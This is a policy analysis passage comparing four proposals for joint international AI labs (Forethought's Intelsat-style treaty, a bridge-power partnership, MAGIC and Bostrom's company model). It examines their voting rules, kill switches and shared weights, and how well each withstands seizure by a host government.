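Forethought also turned the proposal into a draft treaty, which offers the partners much less protection. The treaty puts half of the compute on US territory and half on the territory of "a Founding Member country or countries". The United States is a founding member, so the literal wording would let it host all of the compute. The treaty doesn't provide for kill switches or shared weights. It also drops the rule that two-thirds of the founders must agree to major decisions, and requires only two-thirds of the votes.

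Voting power depends on investment. The United States has 52% of the shares, and the other founders have 15% between them. Another 10% is reserved for countries that follow the project's rules, and outside investors can buy the remaining 23% in stages. Companies that buy shares get no votes. If companies bought the whole 23% and their shares were not counted, the United States would have 52 of 77 votes, or 67.5%, which is enough to make every major decision alone.

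Enforcing the treaty also counts as a major decision. Without the United States, the others would have at most 48% of the votes, so they could never win a vote to enforce the treaty against it.

The ban on outside training has a similar weakness. Members need the project's approval to train a model using more than 10²⁷ operations, roughly twice the estimate for Grok 4. Such approvals aren't on the list of major decisions, so they need only a simple majority, which the United States has. It could let American companies train models above the limit while refusing its partners the same permission. The partners could still train smaller models without approval, which would give them a fallback.

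Forethought published this as work in progress and expects many of the details to be wrong. The missing safeguards would add only a few clauses to the treaty, but their absence matters because after a seizure the partners could rely only on what the United States had signed.

The real Intelsat also began with an American majority. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) recounts that the United States started with 60.1% of the votes in 1964. Important decisions needed another 12.5% from other members. If the members had not agreed within 60 days, 8.5% was enough for some of these decisions, including budgets and launches. Canada, Australia and Japan together held exactly 8.5%, so the Europeans could delay those decisions but not block them. Permanent agreements took effect in 1973 and capped the American share at 40%.

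Forethought's draft treaty is also an interim arrangement, but its permanent replacement could come as late as five years after the project develops AGI. By then the United States would have much less reason to give up votes. Intelsat's members also had the right to own the ground stations on their soil. An American government that seized the satellites would still have needed those stations to reach other countries, whereas a seized AI model would work without help from abroad.

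### The bridge-power blueprint

Abecassis and colleagues designed their partnership of mid-sized economies to escape dependence on the United States and China. They warn that foreign compute providers could tamper with a model, fail to protect its data or cut off access in a political conflict. They add that better hardware security could one day make it harder for a provider to exploit its physical access to the machines. A member that hosts a core facility has the same physical access, but the blueprint has no provisions for a seizure by a member, no shared keys and no rule on who keeps the weights.

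It also leaves open whether the partnership would license the finished model to members, run it centrally on their behalf or release it to everyone. This choice would largely determine what a seizure could achieve. If a central body ran the model at one site, that site's host could cut off all the other members at once, whereas no host could take the model away from members that had their own copies.

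*Can mid-sized economies come together to build frontier AI?*, a later article by contributors to the blueprint, favors having countries train the model together and then run it independently for their own citizens and industries. Running it independently would protect them well against a seizure.

The sites would probably go where there is power. *Access is Not Safety* (Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey, 2026) suggests that Sweden could contribute low-carbon electricity while other members bring more chips or specialized data. This makes sense for construction, but it could put a large share of the partnership's chips in a small country chosen mostly for its electricity.

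The partnership would still buy its chips from American companies. Abecassis and colleagues assume that these sales continue and say that ending the dependence would take a separate investment in chipmaking. Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey estimate that Europe has about a tenth as much working AI compute as the United States and expect the gap to stay large until at least 2030. They also cite the June 2026 order against Anthropic, which cut off the EU's cybersecurity agency and NATO soon after they had gained access to Mythos 5. A joint model would end the partners' reliance on access to American models, but the US government could still restrict the chips.

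The blueprint's budget may also be too small. The blueprint projected that hardware for the leading computing cluster in 2026 would cost $5.7 billion. Colossus 2 has cost roughly eight times as much, though that includes buildings and power equipment. A partnership that spent what the blueprint projected would probably be well behind the frontier. This would defeat much of its purpose but make its sites less tempting to seize.

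### One laboratory for the whole world

*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposes the most concentrated of the four designs, a single facility with a worldwide monopoly on advanced AI. Member states would ban training runs of more than about 10²⁴ operations outside it and make cloud companies enforce the limit. The aim is to prevent a race and let researchers develop safer kinds of AI slowly.

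The facility would be among the most secure on Earth. Its systems would have no connection to the internet, and its scientists would undergo background checks and work in separate groups. They could not join similar AI projects after leaving. *Taking control* (2023), which also proposes MAGIC, adds security clearances and regular tests for weaknesses. These measures protect against spies, thieves and accidental leaks, but none of them would stop the host government from seizing the facility.

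Hausenloy and colleagues want a "geopolitically and geographically neutral and secure location" and suggest a country like Singapore, citing its technical expertise, stability and good relations with both the United States and China. But they don't discuss what would happen if the host seized the facility, or propose giving other members copies of the weights. Even research results meant for member states would leave the facility only after careful vetting.

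Cutting the lab off from the internet would make some safeguards harder to use. If chips needed daily permission from abroad, couriers would have to bring it. Someone would also have to carry any backup copies out of the building.

A worldwide limit on training would make a neutral site more practical. MAGIC would begin with models about as capable as GPT-4, which took roughly 2 × 10²⁵ operations to train by common estimates. About 6,500 H100s running at 40% of their top speed could do that much computation in three months. Singapore could easily power that many chips.

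Hausenloy and colleagues also mention an alternative with fewer than ten coordinated labs, though they warn that it would make security and control harder. But it would prevent one host from seizing everything, which the single facility can't do.

### A company instead of a treaty

In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025), the philosopher Nick Bostrom would leave development to one or more companies that sell shares around the world. Governments, pension funds and private citizens could invest, perhaps with a limit of 20% for any one country. States would take part mainly as shareholders, so this isn't a joint lab in the strict sense. His main example is a single American company.

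He proposes several ways to make expropriation difficult:

- The host government pledges not to nationalize the company or impose confiscatory taxes, and repeats the pledge regularly. Ideally, it also puts this into laws and treaties.
- Holding companies abroad own some of the intellectual property.
- The company puts a significant part of its data centers in other countries, and possibly copies of the weights too.
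- Foreign governments get keys to a shared kill switch.
- Wealthy and politically influential people buy shares, which gives them a personal reason to oppose a seizure.

The switch would be a permission for the American data centers to operate, which would expire unless foreign countries regularly renewed it. In Bostrom's example, no country could stop the sites alone, but any two-thirds of the countries could. With nine foreign countries, any six could stop the sites, so the United States would have to persuade four to keep sending renewal messages. Under Forethought's rule for the weights, it would need five partners.

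### Why Bostrom prefers a company

Bostrom's main argument against a new treaty organization is that property rights and company law already exist. Courts have long applied them, and investors understand them. A "CERN for AGI" or an "Intelsat for AGI" would take longer to set up, need large amounts of public money, and have to win over AI companies that might prefer to remain independent. Bostrom adds that an international staff with diplomatic protections could make it harder to prevent espionage.

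The shareholders are also supposed to help protect the project from seizure. Bostrom compares them to the prominent local families that multinational companies sometimes bring in as co-investors in countries with weak courts. If the government seizes the project, those families lose money too. In a project owned only by states, few influential people in the host country would have as direct a financial stake.

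He concedes that other countries might prefer a joint state project. It could seem more legitimate than a foreign company, and they wouldn't have to let the host tax most of the profits.

American law supports part of his case. The Constitution requires the government to pay fair compensation when it takes private property, a protection that treaties lack. In 1877 the United States took the Black Hills from the Sioux, violating a treaty it had signed nine years earlier. In 1980 the Supreme Court upheld an award of more than $100 million under the compensation rule. The Sioux have refused the money because they want the land back. Members of a joint lab might likewise have a strong claim to money when they wanted the model.

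### Objections to the company model

In an online discussion of Bostrom's paper, one reader argued that foreign governments would not invest because the Trump administration had shown that American guarantees were worthless. Bostrom replied that this was an overstatement, because international investors still wanted American assets and yields on 30-year government bonds weren't especially high by historical standards.

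Bond yields are weak evidence about seizure risk, though. The United States can pay its bonds in dollars that it creates itself, and it would gain little by refusing. Taking control of the world's most capable AI could be worth far more to it than a good reputation with investors.

Another reader pointed out that property rights and company law are weaker in China. Bostrom answered that this makes a Chinese version less likely, but no less desirable than other ways for China to develop AGI. That comparison is fair, but it means the model is of little help in choosing a host with weak courts.

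Some readers disliked that founders and early investors could become enormously rich from companies whose work these readers considered dangerous. Bostrom replied that it would be wrong to confiscate investments people had made under existing rules, though governments could tax very high gains more heavily. The objection also matters for seizure risk, because voters might welcome the expropriation of a company that had made a few people extremely rich. Bostrom expects AGI companies to employ few people and possibly to get the blame for mass unemployment, which would make them tempting targets.

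Others complained that the proposal barely differs from the present system. Bostrom accepts that today's AI industry approximates the proposal, which makes the June 2026 order a useful test. The US government cut off every foreign user without taking any shares from Anthropic's investors. Bostrom's model would allow a similar order, because the company remains subject to its host's laws and the host can block products or stop development on safety grounds.

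The host could also pay the shareholders generously and take sole control of the AI model. Influential investors would then have little reason to object. The design therefore protects foreign investors' wealth better than it protects their governments' access to AI.

### When the largest host acts

Under Forethought's proposal, the United States is the largest host. The founders have already unlocked the weights for use, so the US government can take them from a running copy or order the AI company the project hired to hand them over. If any one founder can operate the kill switches, the other founders can stop the seized chips, but the United States can run the model on its many other chips. The partners keep the project's sites abroad, which hold half of its compute if the treaty requires that split. If the partners also hold encrypted copies, any six of them can recover the latest saved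 version of the model. Both sides then have nearly the same model, but the United States has far more chips.

If the United States moved before anyone had unlocked the finished model, it would get the chips but not the weights.

Suppose the bridge-power partnership has three core facilities and Germany hosts the largest, with 40% of the chips. If Germany seized that facility, it would get those chips and a full copy of the weights, because the usual methods of shared training leave a copy at every site. The other members would still have 60% of the chips and the same weights. Germany would lose their money, researchers and data, and it might have trouble getting more chips if the United States sided with them. The partnership thus handles a seizure well even though its designers did not plan for one, mainly because no member is far stronger than the rest. This depends on having several core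 facilities and copies of the model in more than one country.

MAGIC has only one host, so if Singapore seized the facility, it would have the world's only advanced models and all the equipment used to develop them. But the limit on training runs doesn't remove the chips that exist elsewhere. At 40% of its top speed, a site as large as Colossus 2 could repeat the training of GPT-4 in about nine and a half hours. The United States and China could therefore catch up quickly in raw computing power, though they might need much longer to rediscover MAGIC's methods. Members with few chips would be far worse off. A seizure would also make enemies of both great powers, so Singapore would have little reason to attempt one on its own.

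In Bostrom's example, the United States would seize the company's headquarters, its American data centers and the running model. It could also order the company to shut down its sites abroad or wipe the weights stored there. Bostrom says foreign governments could seize the sites in their countries as a last resort, but they would have to act before the company obeyed the American order. If they succeeded, they would have chips and perhaps a copy of the model, but few of the company's engineers to run it. Otherwise, the foreign shareholders would mostly be left with claims for compensation.

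### When a small host gives in

The United States already has half of the compute and is the state most able to pressure Forethought's smaller hosts. If the other eight founders host equal shares of the rest, each has 6.25% of the total. Suppose the United States threatens Canada's trade until Canada takes over the site it hosts and cooperates. The two countries then control 56.25% of the compute and two of the nine parts of the weights, but they still need parts from four more partners to unlock a stored model.

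The draft treaty also lets one country host the entire second half. If that country were Canada, the United States would end up controlling all of the project's compute. The remaining seven founders could still unlock a saved model, but they would have to run it on chips from outside the project. A rule spreading the second half over several countries would therefore matter almost as much as the half-and-half rule.

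In the bridge-power partnership, Sweden might host a third of the chips because of its electricity supply. The United States could threaten to stop selling chips to Sweden, and no member could make an equal threat in return. The United States might want Sweden to shut down the site or accept conditions on how the partnership uses its model. It probably wouldn't care much about the weights, since American companies would have better models, but China or Russia would have more reason to want a copy. In any of these cases, the other members would keep two-thirds of the chips and their own copies of the weights.

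The United States could also refuse export licenses for new chips to the whole partnership, however widely the members had divided their sites.

If both the United States and China were members of MAGIC, each would help protect MAGIC's neutral host from the other. This protection could fail in a war, or if one of them thought it could obtain the weights before the other noticed. A successful seizure would then be the worst of these cases, because one great power would have the only advanced model and a huge stock of chips to run it, and the other members would have no copy and no second lab.

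Bostrom's company could lose a foreign site in the same way. If China pressed Malaysia to seize a data center there, China might get some chips and a copy of the model. The company would carry on at its other sites. But the foreign sites are also meant to protect investors against the United States, and that only works if small host countries are willing to defy Washington. The United States could use threats to stop Malaysia from taking over the local data center on the investors' behalf.

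The table assumes that the model is running at the seized site and that the members have only the safeguards in each design. For Forethought, it uses the full proposal and assumes that the eight other founders split the second half of the compute equally.

| Design | Largest host seizes: what it holds | What the others still have | Small host gives in: what the stronger state gains | What the others still have |
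|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forethought's Intelsat for AGI | The model and half of the chips, which may stop working | Half of the chips, and a saved model if they have copies | About 6% of the chips and the model | The other sites, and enough parts to unlock a saved model |
| Bridge-power partnership | One core facility and the model | The other core facilities and the same model | One core facility's output or its shutdown, and possibly the model | The other core facilities and the same model, but uncertain chip supplies |
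| MAGIC | The only advanced model and the whole lab | Chips outside the lab, but no copy of the model | The only advanced model and the whole lab | Chips outside the lab, but no copy of the model |
| Bostrom's company | The headquarters, the American sites and the model | Claims for compensation, and foreign sites if their hosts act in time | One foreign site and possibly the model | The company, its other sites and the model |
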